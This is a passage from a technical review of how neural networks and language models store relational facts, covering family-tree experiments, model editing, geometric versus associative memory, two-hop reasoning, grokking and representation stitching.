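| Linear | A matrix and an added vector, computed from derivatives, map the subject to the answer | Near or below 33% |
| Translational | Adding one vector to the subject gives the answer | Near or below 33% on average; high only for husband and wife |
| Bilinear | A fitted matrix gives true pairs high scores | Above 95% at its peak, in layers 6 to 9 |

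The bilinear matrices were fitted on 125 families and tested on 125 others, so the result is not just memorisation. In the failed model, all three probes generally did badly.

The result does not show that relations in the successful model are nonlinear. Since $a^\top M b=(M^\top a)\cdot b$, a bilinear score multiplies the subject by a matrix and takes the dot product of the result with each possible answer. The linear probe used the derivative method of Hernandez and colleagues, which can miss a pattern that a fitted matrix would find. The linear probe also predicted a code in the last layer, while the bilinear probe compared codes from the same layer.

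Kim and colleagues tested whether the matrices follow the algebra of family relations. In the successful model's middle layers, the transposed husband matrix worked as a wife matrix, and the transposed brother matrix worked as a sister matrix. In these families each couple seems to have one son and one daughter, so brother and sister are exact inverses. Multiplying the matrices for mother and husband gave a matrix that identified fathers. The failed model did badly on all these tests. Transposition alone would not have been enough to answer the withheld queries, because the transposed son matrix would match both parents, leaving the network to choose the father.

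### What happens after an edit

If a network stores a fact and its reverse separately, changing one can leave the other unchanged. This is a practical problem for *model editing*, which aims to correct individual facts without retraining the whole model. *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing* (2026) reports a measure of mismatch between an edited fact and a new wording, which was 0.718 for an English paraphrase and 0.829 for the inverse statement across 21 facts.

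Kim and colleagues changed one person's husband in their family models, making 50 separate edits per model. For each edit, they adjusted the output weights of one layer's feedforward block, the part of a transformer layer that processes each position separately, and repeated this for all 12 layers. Models that had learned reversal and models that had not both learned the new husband almost perfectly. The researchers then tested facts that should change with the edit: the new husband's wife, the children's father, and the new husband's son and daughter. The models that had learned reversal usually updated these facts and also kept more of their unrelated facts intact. The other models almost never updated the related facts.

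Across models, the bilinear probe's best accuracy predicted how well edits spread, with $R^2=0.939$. The models fell largely into successes and failures, and a gap between two clusters can produce a high correlation by itself, so this figure may overstate the relationship within either group. Edits worked best at layers 1 to 4, well before the layers where the probe worked best. Kim and colleagues suggest that an edit has to change a person's code while the network is still forming it.

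### Whether the structure causes reversal

Kim and colleagues show that bilinear structure accompanies reversal, but not that it causes it. They edited a fact in models with and without the structure, but did not alter the structure itself while holding everything else fixed. Another difference between the models could therefore explain both the probe results and the spread of the edits.

Stronger weight decay might produce both reversal and matrices that a bilinear probe can recover, even if the network does not use those matrices to answer. In some transformers, weight decay tends to produce weight matrices with a small sum of singular values, and this tendency also fills in the reverse fact in the example of Alice and Bob. Reversal accuracy in Ma and colleagues' language model also depended on weight decay, rising from 12% at a setting of 0.15 to 55% at 0.30 and falling to 33% at 0.45.

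A direct test would resemble the Miles Davis experiment. Researchers would use the fitted father matrix to calculate a small change to a child's code that should make another man in the family the highest-scoring father, then make that change inside the network and check whether its answer switches to him. A change of equal size in a random direction should not switch the answer to him. Kim and colleagues propose a related test, intervening on attention heads that behave like the fitted matrices, but leave it to future work.

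## How small transformers store relational facts

Where a network stores facts may affect whether an edit to one fact spreads to related facts. A transformer can store facts in the embeddings of the entities or in the weights that process those embeddings. Most theories of factual recall assumed that the embeddings are arbitrary labels and that the weights store the facts. Two 2026 studies of small transformers found that training tends to store much of the information in the embeddings, even when nothing obvious forces it to.

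To complete (Colin, has-mother, ?), a one-layer transformer first looks up the embeddings of the two tokens. *Attention* then adds information from earlier tokens to the last one, so the vector $h$ at "has-mother" also carries information about Colin. A feedforward block, often called an *MLP* (multilayer perceptron), passes $h$ through one or more layers of hidden units and adds the result to it. To score a possible answer, the network takes the dot product of this sum with the answer's output vector $o$:

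$$\text{score}(\text{Victoria})=o_{\text{Victoria}}\cdot\big(h+\text{MLP}(h)\big).$$

### A lookup table or a map

In *associative memory*, an entity's embedding $\Phi(u)$ is only a key, like a call number that a library assigns at random. The facts are in a weight matrix $W$. If $E$ is the set of pairs that the network has to memorise, the score for answer $v$ given $u$ is

$$f(u)[v]=\Phi(u)^\top W\,\Phi(v),\qquad W=\sum_{(x,y)\in E}\Phi(x)\,\Phi(y)^\top.$$

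When the keys have length 1 and are at right angles, this score is 1 for every memorised pair and 0 for every other pair. The keys don't have to be exactly at right angles. Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024), in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, showed that shallow transformers with random keys can store nearly as many facts as their parameters allow. *Learning to Recall with Transformers Beyond Orthogonal Embeddings* (2026) extended the analysis to networks that learn from a limited number of examples, and reported the same capacity under certain conditions.

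Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, contrast this with *geometric memory*, which in its simplest form has no table:

$$f(u)[v]=\Phi(u)\cdot\Phi(v).$$

Here the facts are stored in the arrangement of the embeddings. The paper's lay summary compares associative memory to a two-column list of neighbouring countries and geometric memory to an atlas.

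Suppose the training data forms two separate chains of three nodes, pairing $a$ with $b$ and $b$ with $c$ in one, and $d$ with $e$ and $e$ with $f$ in the other. A lookup table scores both $(a,c)$ and $(a,d)$ as 0, so its scores don't reflect that $a$ and $c$ belong to the same chain.

A map can use an *eigenvector* of each chain. This is a list of numbers, one per node, such that the numbers of a node's neighbours always add up to the node's own number multiplied by a fixed factor, the *eigenvalue*. Eigenvectors do much the same job here as modes do in singular value decomposition. The top eigenvector of the first chain is 0.5 for $a$, 0.71 for $b$ and 0.5 for $c$, with an eigenvalue of $\sqrt2\approx1.41$. The neighbours of $b$, for instance, add up to 1, which is 1.41 × 0.71. Scaling these numbers by the square root of the eigenvalue, and giving each chain its own axis, produces the embeddings

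$$a=c=(0.59,0),\quad b=(0.84,0),\quad d=f=(0,0.59),\quad e=(0,0.84).$$

| Pair | Together in training? | Score from lookup table | Score from map |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a,b$ | yes | 1 | 0.50 |
| $a,c$ | no | 0 | 0.35 |
| $a,d$ | no | 0 | 0 |
| $b,b$ | no | 0 | 0.71 |

The map gives the two ends of a chain, $a$ and $c$, a score of 0.35 although they never occurred together, and it gives any pair from different chains a score of 0. The map is less precise as a result. Its best match for $b$ is $b$ itself, a side effect that real networks usually learn to suppress. The score for $(a,c)$ is also wrong if the task is to identify neighbours.

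Each chain has one more eigenvector with a non-zero eigenvalue. Its entries are 0.5, −0.71 and 0.5, and its eigenvalue is −1.41. Adding its contribution lowers the score of $(a,c)$ by 0.35 and that of $(b,b)$ by 0.71, and raises that of $(a,b)$ by 0.5, which restores the lookup table's scores exactly. The map scores distant relatives above strangers only because it omits this contribution.

### Finding the first node of an unseen path

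To tell the two kinds of memory apart, Noroozizadeh and colleagues used a task that should be very hard with a lookup table. In a *path-star graph*, thousands of separate paths of equal length run outwards from one central node. Bachmann and Nagarajan had designed the graph to defeat networks that learn to predict one token at a time. In some training examples, the network predicts a neighbour of a given node, and these examples cover every edge in both directions. In others, it is given the last node of a path, its leaf, and predicts the first node after the centre. Noroozizadeh and colleagues trained the network on this second kind for only 75% of the paths and tested it on the rest.

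With a lookup table, the network would have to find the node before the leaf, then the node before that, and so on back to the centre. Training provides feedback only on the final answer, so a procedure with one wrong step does no better than one with every step wrong, and gradient descent has no partial success to build on. Noroozizadeh and colleagues expect learning time to grow exponentially with path length, but they infer this from related tasks, and no proof exists for this one.

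A 12-layer transformer nevertheless learned the task. On graphs of up to 50,000 nodes, it predicted the first node on the path to unseen leaves with up to 100% accuracy, whereas guessing among 10,000 paths would be right 0.01% of the time. Mamba, a sequence model without attention, also succeeded. The transformer failed when the researchers froze its embeddings at random values, even after 50,000 passes through the data. Transformers also did no better than chance when the prompt listed the edges of a new, tiny graph, so the success depended on having the graph stored in the weights.

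The embeddings suggest how the network did it. The researchers plotted the similarity between the leaf of every path and the first node of every path as a heatmap. A clear diagonal showed that leaves were closer to the first node of their own path than to those of other paths, just as $a$ is closer to $c$ than to $d$ in the example. With such embeddings, the network can answer in one step by choosing the neighbour of the centre whose embedding best matches the leaf's.

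A transformer trained only on edges that point away from the centre, without the reversed edges, did badly on the task, which Noroozizadeh and colleagues link to the reversal curse. On tiny graphs, though, one direction was enough to produce a map. The researchers also tried a harder graph in which paths branch at every node, and accuracy was well above chance. It was lower when the test covered whole branches that no training path had entered.

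### Why not a lookup table?

A network can use either kind of memory, or a mixture of the two. Noroozizadeh and colleagues tested the usual explanations for why a network might be more likely to learn organised codes and rejected each of them.

The diagonal also appeared when training included only edges, so a network does not seem to need a path-finding task to organise its embeddings this way. With edge-only training, the diagonal was clearer in Mamba than in the transformer. After brief further training on first nodes alone, the edge-trained transformer reached high accuracy on unseen paths, but its accuracy soon fell.

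Small transformers can learn a map of a graph even when they have room to store every edge in a lookup table. According to Nichani and colleagues, a block with at least $d^2$ weights can store about $d^2$ pairs. With 384 dimensions, that is about 147,000 pairs, enough for the graph's roughly 50,000 edges, or 100,000 counting both directions. Noroozizadeh and colleagues tested capacity directly on tiny graphs. With frozen embeddings, the networks memorised every edge in their single trainable layer. With trainable embeddings, the same networks produced a map, even without weight decay.

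In wide networks, the lookup table is easier to learn than the map. Gradient descent found the table in two steps, while the map took about 100. The table forms quickly because a single step adds $\Phi(x)\Phi(y)^\top$ to $W$ for each training pair, up to a constant, and this sum is the table. The comparison is not entirely clean, since the networks that found the table in two steps had 512 dimensions and a learning rate of 0.1, at which no map formed. With only 32 dimensions, the table took about 500 steps. Still, wide networks formed a map even though they could easily have learned a table.

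A map that places nodes as points is not always more compact than a table of edges. For a ring of 16 nodes, a table has to record one 4-bit name for each of the 16 edges, which takes 64 bits, or 128 if it covers both directions. A map on a flat surface needs two coordinates per node with about eight possible values each, which takes 96 bits and covers both directions. The two sizes differ by a factor that doesn't grow with the ring. In ordinary classification tasks, by contrast, a table grows as examples are added, while a general rule stays the same size.

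### Slow patterns survive

To study the map alone, Noroozizadeh and colleagues removed the layer that could hold a table. In the resulting two-layer network, the score for nodes $i$ and $j$ is the dot product of their embeddings, and training covers only the edges. If the rows of $V$ are the embeddings, each training step changes them by

$$\Delta V=\eta\,C\,V,\qquad C=(D^{-1}A-P)+(D^{-1}A-P)^\top.$$

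The matrix $D^{-1}A$ contains the correct probabilities, with each neighbour of a node equally likely, and $P$ contains the network's current probabilities. Each step multiplies the part of $V$ along an eigenvector of $C$ with eigenvalue $\lambda$ by $1+\eta\lambda$.

The eigenvalues of $C$ start out negative, so every part of the embeddings shrinks, but at very different speeds. Patterns that vary slowly across the graph have eigenvalues near 0, and jagged patterns have strongly negative ones. If $\eta=0.01$, for example, a pattern with an eigenvalue of −1 falls to 0.7% of its original size after 500 steps, while one with an eigenvalue of −0.01 is still at 95%. Meanwhile the embeddings become more alike, which pushes the eigenvalues up towards 0. The eigenvalues of the slowly varying patterns reach 0 first, and those patterns stop shrinking. On a ring, only two patterns remained, and they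 place the nodes around a circle, although the network had 100 dimensions available.

Slow patterns carry information about the whole graph. Repeatedly multiplying the adjacency matrix by itself counts routes of two steps, three steps and so on, and the patterns with the largest eigenvalues increasingly dominate the result. A network that keeps only these patterns therefore roughly encodes which nodes are connected by routes of several steps. Earlier theories derived the same preference for top eigenvectors by assuming a narrow layer, a penalty on the weights, early stopping or training on longer routes, but here it appeared without any of them.

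The argument is informal and relies on the eigenvectors of $C$ staying fixed during training, which the researchers observed but could not explain. It also applies only to a network with no room for a table, so it can't explain why deeper networks that could use a table build a map instead. Noroozizadeh and colleagues leave that question open, along with how to measure how much of each a network uses. The transformers' maps were messier than those of the two-layer network, and the researchers suspect that some associative memory was mixed in.

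The map does not always form. In most of these experiments, the starting embeddings were small, with a standard deviation of 0.02. When the researchers raised this to 1 and used a low learning rate, a network trained on a ring learned a pure lookup table. A higher learning rate, weight decay or dropout (randomly switching off units during training) brought the geometry back. The theory of Saxe and colleagues also depended on small starting weights, so the starting scale may strongly affect which codes a network learns.

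### A subject's embedding can hold its answers

All the edges in these graphs express one relation, "is next to". In *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, Shauli Ravfogel and colleagues considered $N$ subjects and $R$ relations. Each relation pairs the subjects at random with $N$ possible answers, so the facts have no pattern that would let a model store them more compactly.

Their proof builds a one-layer transformer that stores each subject's answers in the subject's own embedding. Suppose that the code for James is (1, 0, 1) and the code for Victoria is (0, 1, 1). Colin's embedding holds his father's code followed by his mother's:

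$$\text{Colin}=(1,0,1\,|\,0,1,1).$$

The MLP then selects the block for the queried relation. A simple way to do this is to give each number $z$ in the embedding a hidden unit that outputs $\max(0,\,z+q-1)$, where $q$ is 1 if $z$ is in that block and 0 otherwise. For has-mother, the three units of the father block output 0 and the other three output 0, 1 and 1, so the answer is Victoria. These units contain no information about Colin, James or Victoria, and would work equally well for a different family.

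In the actual construction, the code of each answer takes $6\log N$ numbers, so an embedding dimension of

$$d=6R\log N+1=O(R\log N)$$

is enough, and the width of the MLP also grows only as $R\log N$. Doubling the number of subjects therefore adds a fixed number of dimensions per relation. In practice, training needed far fewer dimensions than the formula allows. For 4,096 subjects and 16 relations the formula gives about 800 with natural logarithms, and 128 were enough.

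Storing the facts in the embedding table does not compress them. The table has $N\times d$ numbers, so it grows with the number of facts, and Ravfogel and colleagues note that the total parameter count is similar to that of a network that stores its facts in the MLP. At 128 dimensions, the table has 524,288 numbers for 65,536 facts. It does reduce computation, because a query reads only one row of the table but has to pass through all the weights of an MLP.

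To test whether training follows the formula, Ravfogel and colleagues kept eight relations, varied the number of subjects $N$ from 128 to 32,768, and searched for the smallest dimension $d$ that gave 95% accuracy. With trainable embeddings, $d$ grew in proportion to $\log N$. With frozen random embeddings, it grew roughly as $N$ when the MLP had a fixed width and as $\sqrt N$ when its width was $4d$. We would expect these rates if the MLP has to store the facts, because its number of weights is proportional to $d$ at fixed width and to $d^2$ at width $4d$.

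### Swapping facts under a frozen MLP

A network could have answers in its embeddings and still take them from somewhere else, so Ravfogel and colleagues tested whether changing the embeddings changed the answers. In one of two interventions, they used the linear maps that read a subject's answers to compute the smallest change to its embedding that would replace one answer with another. In the family example, this would give Colin a different mother but the same father. In networks with enough dimensions, the targeted answer changed as intended and the answers to other relations mostly stayed the same.

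In the second test, the researchers froze the trained network and invented a new set of random facts. They computed subject embeddings that would encode the new facts in the old format, inserted them, and queried the network without further training. It answered with substantial accuracy, whereas an MLP that had memorised the original facts would have been at chance. When they repeated the test on networks trained with frozen embeddings, accuracy was indeed close to chance.

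Networks that are too small make mistakes that support the same conclusion. A network with 48 dimensions for 16 relations got 59% of queries right. In 84% of its errors, it answered for the right subject but the wrong relation, like naming Colin's father when asked for his mother. Random errors would be of this kind 0.37% of the time. A network with frozen embeddings and similar accuracy made this kind of mistake in 39% of its errors.

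For pretrained language models, the evidence is only correlational and comes from linear maps that Ravfogel and colleagues trained to read answers from a subject's representation. When the subject was a person, the mean reciprocal rank of the right answer was 0.44 at the first layer and 0.69 at the best one. So pretrained models may hold a subject's answers in a form that a linear map can read, but much of that form develops as the layers process the name. The researchers did not run the swap test or the freeze test on these models.

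### Two relations in a row

A *two-hop* query chains two relations. To answer "Who is the father of Colin's mother?", a network has to get from Colin to Victoria, the *bridge entity*, and from her to Christopher. If it answers directly, without writing down Victoria's name, storing facts in embeddings becomes expensive. Colin's embedding would need the answer to every possible chain, which for 16 relations means 256 chains of two hops and 65,536 of four. Ravfogel and colleagues compared three constructions for $k$ hops:

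| How the network answers | Layers | Embedding dimension | MLP width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directly, with facts in the MLP | $k$ | $O(k+\log N+\log R)$ | $O(NR)$ |
| Directly, with all chains in the embeddings | $k$ | $O(R^k\log N+k)$ | $O(R^k\log N)$ |
| One written step at a time | 1 | $O(R\log N+k)$ | $O(R\log N)$ |

Counting how many different sets of facts a network of a given size can distinguish gives a lower bound on the size it needs. The bound shows that a network that answers directly can't avoid most of the extra size for multi-hop questions when its embeddings are either small or very large, but it leaves a gap in between. Writing out the steps, known as *chain of thought*, removes the need for extra size because each name the network writes becomes an input, so the network can then read that person's embedding. In experiments with 2,048 subjects and 256 dimensions, networks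 that wrote out the steps were nearly perfect even for four hops and 16 relations, while the accuracy of networks that answered directly fell sharply as hops and relations increased.

The apparent conflict between this result and the path-star experiment, in which a transformer covered up to ten steps without writing out intermediate steps, probably comes from the different questions asked. To find the first node of a path, a network only has to know which of the centre's neighbours is on the same path as the leaf, and a map of closeness contains that information. Closeness alone can't identify "the father of Colin's mother", because several people are equally close to Colin. It is also little help with random facts, because each subject's relations lead to unrelated entities.

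Both accounts put facts into trainable embeddings, but they describe different kinds of structure. In Noroozizadeh and colleagues' networks, the embeddings contain information about pairs that never occurred together. Ravfogel and colleagues predict that a subject's embedding contains only that subject's own facts, and that anything further takes extra computation or storage. Noroozizadeh and colleagues consider the associative view sufficient for unrelated facts. Results from the frozen-embedding networks support this. These networks memorised single facts well when they were large enough, but failed on unseen paths and on nearly all chained queries.

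### Learning to combine facts long after memorising them

Some networks first memorise their training examples and begin to answer unseen ones only after much more training. This late generalisation is called *grokking*. Noroozizadeh and colleagues consider the change from a lookup table to a map one of its simplest cases. Transformers also learn two-hop queries this way. In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on single facts and on two-hop facts built from some of them. Long after fitting the training data, the networks could answer new two-hop queries, but only if each fact involved had already appeared in some two-hop training example.

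*How do Transformers Learn Implicit Reasoning?* (Ye, Yao and colleagues, 2025) found that the second hop is the obstacle in two-hop reasoning. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) confirmed this in an eight-layer transformer and investigated the cause. The model eventually answered queries correctly when it had seen the first fact only in isolation, as long as the second had appeared as a second hop in training. When the model had seen the second fact only in isolation, accuracy stayed near chance.

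By the fifth layer, the network had computed the bridge entity. To test whether its code for that entity was general, the researchers replaced it with the code from a different fact with the same answer. For example, the code for Victoria from "Arthur's sister" could replace the one from "Colin's mother". Early in training, this swap usually made the final answer wrong, but it stopped doing so around the time the network began to succeed on unseen combinations. The later code is close to Hinton's canonical code, which would be the same for Victoria whichever query led to her.

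The second hop fails for a different reason. For an isolated fact such as (Victoria, has-father, Christopher), the lower layers find the answer, and the upper layers only turn it into an output. In single-fact queries, a linear map from the fifth layer reproduced the final layer almost perfectly. In a two-hop query, the upper layers have to retrieve Victoria's father, but training on the isolated fact did not teach them to do so. Zhang and colleagues tested this explanation by training only the upper layers on the isolated facts, given as hidden codes instead of tokens. The network then did much better on the queries it had failed. A looped transformer, which runs the same layers twice so that both hops use the same stored facts, also generalised to every kind of test query.

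Looping does not always help. *DiscoLoop* (2026) reports that ordinary looped transformers train inefficiently and still generalise imperfectly to isolated facts. Its remedy is to feed the network's intermediate guess back in as a token embedding, alongside the hidden state. But in a stricter test, *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) found that a looped transformer, an eight-layer transformer and DiscoLoop all correctly answered at most 1.2% of queries about isolated facts. One difference is that the training data in this test had only two two-hop sentences for each single fact in the composed group, and Zhang and Chen acknowledge that looped models can succeed when there are many more.

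Zhang and Chen then built looped networks, called Baton, that write the bridge entity into a separate slot for the second round to read. The slot holds the entity as a token embedding, the form it takes in a single fact. When training corrected only the final answers, two of the three versions were almost perfect. When trained to predict every token, as language models are, the best version reached an average peak of 78%, and every run ended below the level it kept under answer-only training. The decline came from the second hop, while the network could still recall both single facts.

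### The same fact in a second position

The failures might come from the training data more than from the architecture. In *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers*, Venuto and Venuto (2026) used an ordinary eight-layer transformer with no loops. They presented each individual fact both in its usual form and in a second format, where a placeholder token moved the relation to the position it has in the second hop of a query. This added no two-hop examples. In a world of 200 entities and 20 relations, the network eventually answered all two-hop queries about isolated facts correctly, whereas without the second format its accuracy stayed near zero.

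The method failed or worked only partly in three variations. The network failed when only the isolated facts appeared in the new format, so both groups of facts had to appear in it. Generalisation was partial when some of the isolated facts were missing from the new format. Without any two-hop training examples, the network could not answer two-hop queries about either group. Venuto and Venuto suggest that the shared format links the isolated facts to a computation that the network learns from the other group.

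Extra formats have been less successful in text closer to ordinary language. In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) tried nine ways of adding to the training text about invented people. Even when their models answered 97% of single-fact questions correctly, they never learned to combine facts about people who had not appeared in any combined facts. The two results may differ because of the formats, the use of sentences or the small size of Venuto and Venuto's world, and no experiment has yet separated these explanations.

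### Giving a grokked network new facts

If long training teaches a network a general rule for combining facts, the rule should also work for facts that the network learns later. *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (He, Zhang et al., 2026) tested this on transformers that share weights between layers, which should give them the best chance. The dataset had 2,000 entities and 40,000 facts, and 5% of the facts never appeared in two-hop training. The networks fitted their training data after about 100,000 steps. They needed another 200,000 to find the bridge entity in queries about these held-out facts, and about a million in total to answer those queries reliably.

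The researchers then added 2,000 new facts, along with some old facts and old two-hop queries to prevent forgetting. When a new fact was the first hop and an old one the second, the network could combine them immediately. When the new fact was the second hop, the network usually found the right bridge entity but not the answer. It needed either another long period of training or many more examples of the new facts in combination. So the *circuit*, the chain of internal steps the network had learned for two-hop queries, could immediately use new facts in its first half but not in its second.

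Long training wasn't essential either. When He and colleagues added two-hop examples that used the isolated facts in both positions, the network reached the same internal solution within 300,000 steps and performed equally well on new facts. They think grokking gradually connects memorised facts to a circuit that already exists for the frequently combined ones.

In another variant, the added examples used the isolated facts only as second hops. Accuracy on unseen queries rose late in training, as is typical of grokking, but the networks did not form the circuit, and the bridge entity did not appear in their middle layers. They later memorised new facts but could not combine them with old ones. A late rise in accuracy is therefore poor evidence that a network has learned to go through the bridge entity. Venuto and Venuto's network could also be answering correctly without doing so, because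 their method gives it extra training on isolated facts as second hops, and they offer their explanation of the method as a hypothesis.

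## Whether the findings repeat in other networks and in language models

Hinton named his features by inspecting one set of trained weights, and cybertronai looked closely at only one of its ten runs. Baek, Li and Tegmark (2024) repeated the experiment on a larger scale in *Generalization from Starvation*. They trained small networks on the family trees of the Kennedys, the Nehru-Gandhis and the Rothschilds, from 200 random starts, and looked for the same representations inside large language models. They reported "hints of universality", meaning that networks of very different sizes seem to learn equivalent representations.

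### A cone of descendants

In these networks each person has the same embedding whether they come first or second in a question. A small feedforward network, the *decoder*, takes two people's embeddings and outputs the probability that a relation holds between them. Hinton's network had to output the names of Colin's aunts, whereas this one answers yes-or-no questions, such as whether Caroline Kennedy is a descendant of Joseph.

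When "descendant of" was the only relation, many of the trained networks arranged people in a plane so that each person's descendants lay inside a cone starting at that person's point. Everyone's cone had the same shape and direction. If the plane is turned so that the edges of the cone are horizontal and vertical, B is a descendant of A whenever both of B's coordinates are smaller:

$$P(B\text{ descends from }A)=\sigma\!\left(\frac{a_1-b_1}{w}\right)\sigma\!\left(\frac{a_2-b_2}{w}\right),$$

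where $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $w$ sets how sharp the edges are.

Suppose that Joseph is at (5, 5), his sons John and Robert are at (2, 4) and (4, 2), John's daughter Caroline is at (1, 3), and $w=0.2$. Caroline is below John on both coordinates, so the probability that she is his descendant is 0.99. She is below Robert on the first coordinate but above him on the second, so the probability that she is Robert's descendant is 0.007. Neither brother is below the other on both coordinates, so neither counts as the other's descendant. A single dimension would not be enough, because one brother would have to be below the other.

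The cone also makes it possible to infer relations that were left out of training. If John is below Joseph on both coordinates and Caroline is below John on both, then Caroline must also be below Joseph on both. Baek and colleagues call a representation optimal if the codes and the decoder together guarantee logical properties of this kind.

They wrote that networks with different random starts converge to the cone, but by their counts the results are less uniform. To check a run, they fitted a simple map from its embeddings to the plane described above and tested whether the formula then reached at least 99% accuracy.

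| Family | Runs that fitted all training facts (of 200) | Runs that also matched the formula |
|---|---|---|
| Kennedy | 123 | 57 |
| Nehru-Gandhi | 199 | 171 |
| Rothschild | 190 | 124 |

The last column may understate how many networks learned a cone. Stretching one axis unevenly, for example by moving Joseph from (5, 5) to (50, 5), doesn't change any answer, and the two arrangements are equivalent under Baek and colleagues' definition. The fitted map can undo only nearly even stretching, so some cones would fail the test. For the Kennedys, the share of successful runs with a cone could be 46% or higher.

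### Eighteen relations

Baek and colleagues also trained networks on 18 family relations at once, including father, sister, uncle and brother-in-law. Most of the networks that fitted all their training facts encoded generation and sex, and plots of the embeddings also grouped siblings and couples. However, the analysis covers only these successful runs, which for the Kennedys were 52 of 200.

Hinton's network learned a feature for generation but not for sex. He attributed this to the queries, whose answers never depended on the sex of the person asked about. The new networks fit his explanation. Whether Robert is John's brother or sister depends on Robert's sex, so the network needs that information for at least one of the two people in a question, and it uses the same embedding for both.

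### Joining two networks

Two networks can use the same arrangement of people in different orientations, so comparing their units one by one is not informative. *Stitching* avoids the problem by connecting the first part of one network to the last part of another through a small trainable map, while the weights of both networks stay fixed. Baek and colleagues used an *almost affine* map,

$$f(E)=b+CE+\epsilon\,q(E),$$

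which shifts, rotates and stretches the codes $E$ and adds a small quadratic correction $\epsilon\,q(E)$. The accuracy of the second network's decoder on the translated codes measures how equivalent the two representations are. For networks trained on 18 relations, many pairs scored strikingly high.

Researchers used purely affine maps to join language models from the OPT, Pythia, Mistral and Llama families, with between 410 million and 8 billion parameters. They trained only the map, on predicting the next token. The joined models wrote fluent text but predicted slightly worse than the originals. Middle layers were the easiest to join, and the embedding layer was extremely hard to join to anything. Some joins skipped much of the second model's processing. For example, the first 16 layers of Pythia-410M worked with layers 2 to 23 of Pythia-1.4B.

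For the comparison with family trees, researchers asked language models to recall the Kennedy family tree and recorded the activity at the last token of each person's name. They kept only the people whose relations the model mostly got right, reduced the activity to its ten main components, and stitched the result to the small networks' decoders. The reduced activity from Llama-3.1-70B worked better than random embeddings, both when the model had learned the tree in training and when the prompt described an invented one. In many models, the strongest component corresponded to sex, and generation appeared in the next few.

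This evidence for a shared code is suggestive at best. With ten components, the map has 66 adjustable numbers for each coordinate of the output, which could fit almost any arrangement of a small family, although the small $\epsilon$ limits 55 of them. The argument therefore depends on the comparison with random embeddings. Most first names also reveal sex, so a model that had never read about the Kennedys would probably still separate Rose from Robert. Baek and colleagues also didn't change a language model's representation of a person's generation to see whether its answers changed.

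Baek and colleagues found that different language models' representations of the Kennedys were most similar in the early and middle layers, and between models of similar size. They measured similarity with centered kernel alignment (CKA). *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* showed that the CKA score expected by chance rises with layer width. Baek and colleagues do not report correcting for this, so the pattern they found might partly reflect the widths of the layers they compared.

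### Families described in a prompt

*Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models* (Qin, Cohen and Reddy, 2026) tested whether 11 open models, with about 600 million to 70 billion parameters, could infer family relations from facts in a prompt. A typical prompt gave the facts that Alice has a daughter, Beth, and that Beth has a daughter, Carol, followed by a question about an unstated relation, such as who Alice's granddaughter is. Models above about ten billion parameters answered well, even when random three-letter strings replaced the names.

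To find out what the activity at a name contains, Qin and colleagues ran the model on a second family, Daisy, Eve and Fiona, and copied the activity at "Eve" over the activity at the first "Beth". The model then treated Eve as Alice's daughter and Carol's mother, which was Beth's place in the original family. If the activity at "Eve" had recorded the fact "her mother is Daisy", that fact would have moved with it.

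The activity at a name was roughly a sum of two vectors, one for the name and one for the role:

$$a(\text{Beth, daughter of the first person})\approx\phi(\text{Beth})+\phi(\text{role}).$$

The difference between two role vectors, measured with one set of names, could be used to swap two people's roles in another family. This resembles the separation of features that Hinton found, but here a role is a person's position in a family described in the input, which the model must infer as it processes that input.

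These models mostly seem to have stored each stated link separately and combined the links when asked. They mostly did not place people in a system of coordinates like the cone. Qin and colleagues replaced the activity at the last person, Carol, with activity from a prompt that began "Alice has mother Beth". If the models had stored a coordinate for Carol, it would have reflected this different first link and changed the answer about how she is related to Alice. The answers generally followed the original first sentence. There were exceptions, mostly with family trees, which Qin and colleagues could not explain.

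Researchers could edit a model to plant a false memory that worked in only one direction. After an edit, the model answered that Beth's mother was Daisy but still answered that Alice's daughter was Beth. A network can therefore have a well-organised code for roles and still use different stored information to answer a question and its inverse.

### What a successful stitch can show

Stitching can succeed between networks that have learned very different things. In *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025) trained one network to recognise handwritten digits in grey images, with 99.0% accuracy, and another to name the colour of plain squares. They then joined the early part of the colour network to the late part of the digit network through a map trained to send each colour to a particular digit. The stitched network gave the assigned digit 100% of the time. Replacing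 the early part of the colour network with ten clusters of random numbers also worked.

In the stitched image networks, the map only had to send ten well-separated groups to ten places that the second network could tell apart. Predicting the next token in ordinary text requires many more distinctions, so the stitched language models are stronger evidence of similarity. But a second model's ability to use the first model's codes doesn't show that the two models encode the same concepts.

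*How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (2024) also found that a map trained on the final task can make a different layer look more similar to a given layer than that layer is to itself, by feeding the second network activity unlike anything it normally receives. Baek and colleagues trained their language model stitches this way, which may help explain why middle layers joined so easily to much earlier ones. The 2024 paper recommends training the map to reproduce the second network's own activity instead. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* offers a different explanation for the problem, that ordinary stitching ignores which changes in the input leave each model's representations unchanged.

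### Does scarcity produce shared codes?

Baek and colleagues attribute shared codes to *starvation*. A decoder with too few weights cannot fit the facts, while one with too many can memorise them whatever the embeddings look like. A network needs embeddings that are easy to decode only when its decoder is between these extremes, and such embeddings also give the right answers for unseen pairs. In their experiments, very large decoders still fitted nearly all the training facts but were less accurate on held-out facts. Baek and colleagues suggest that large language models are starved too, because many skills have to share the same weights.

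The experiments support this account only for small decoders. Nobody measured competition between skills in a language model, and other networks learned organised codes even when they had capacity to spare. In Noroozizadeh and colleagues' experiments, networks with ample capacity for a lookup table still arranged the nodes of a graph as a map. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) trained transformers on sequences produced by several separate hidden processes. The networks represented each process separately, even when they were wide enough to represent every combination. With three processes of three states each, for example, a joint code needs 26 numbers to give the probabilities of the 27 combinations, while separate codes need only six. A preference for the smaller code does not seem to require a shortage of capacity.

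Different networks could also learn similar codes because they need to tolerate errors in their weights, which favours codes that reflect the task. Braun and colleagues tested this in networks of rectified units by comparing ordinary trained networks with altered copies that had the same outputs. The copies with rescaled units or useless extra units lost accuracy faster than the originals when noise disturbed the weights.

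### The same picture from two different networks

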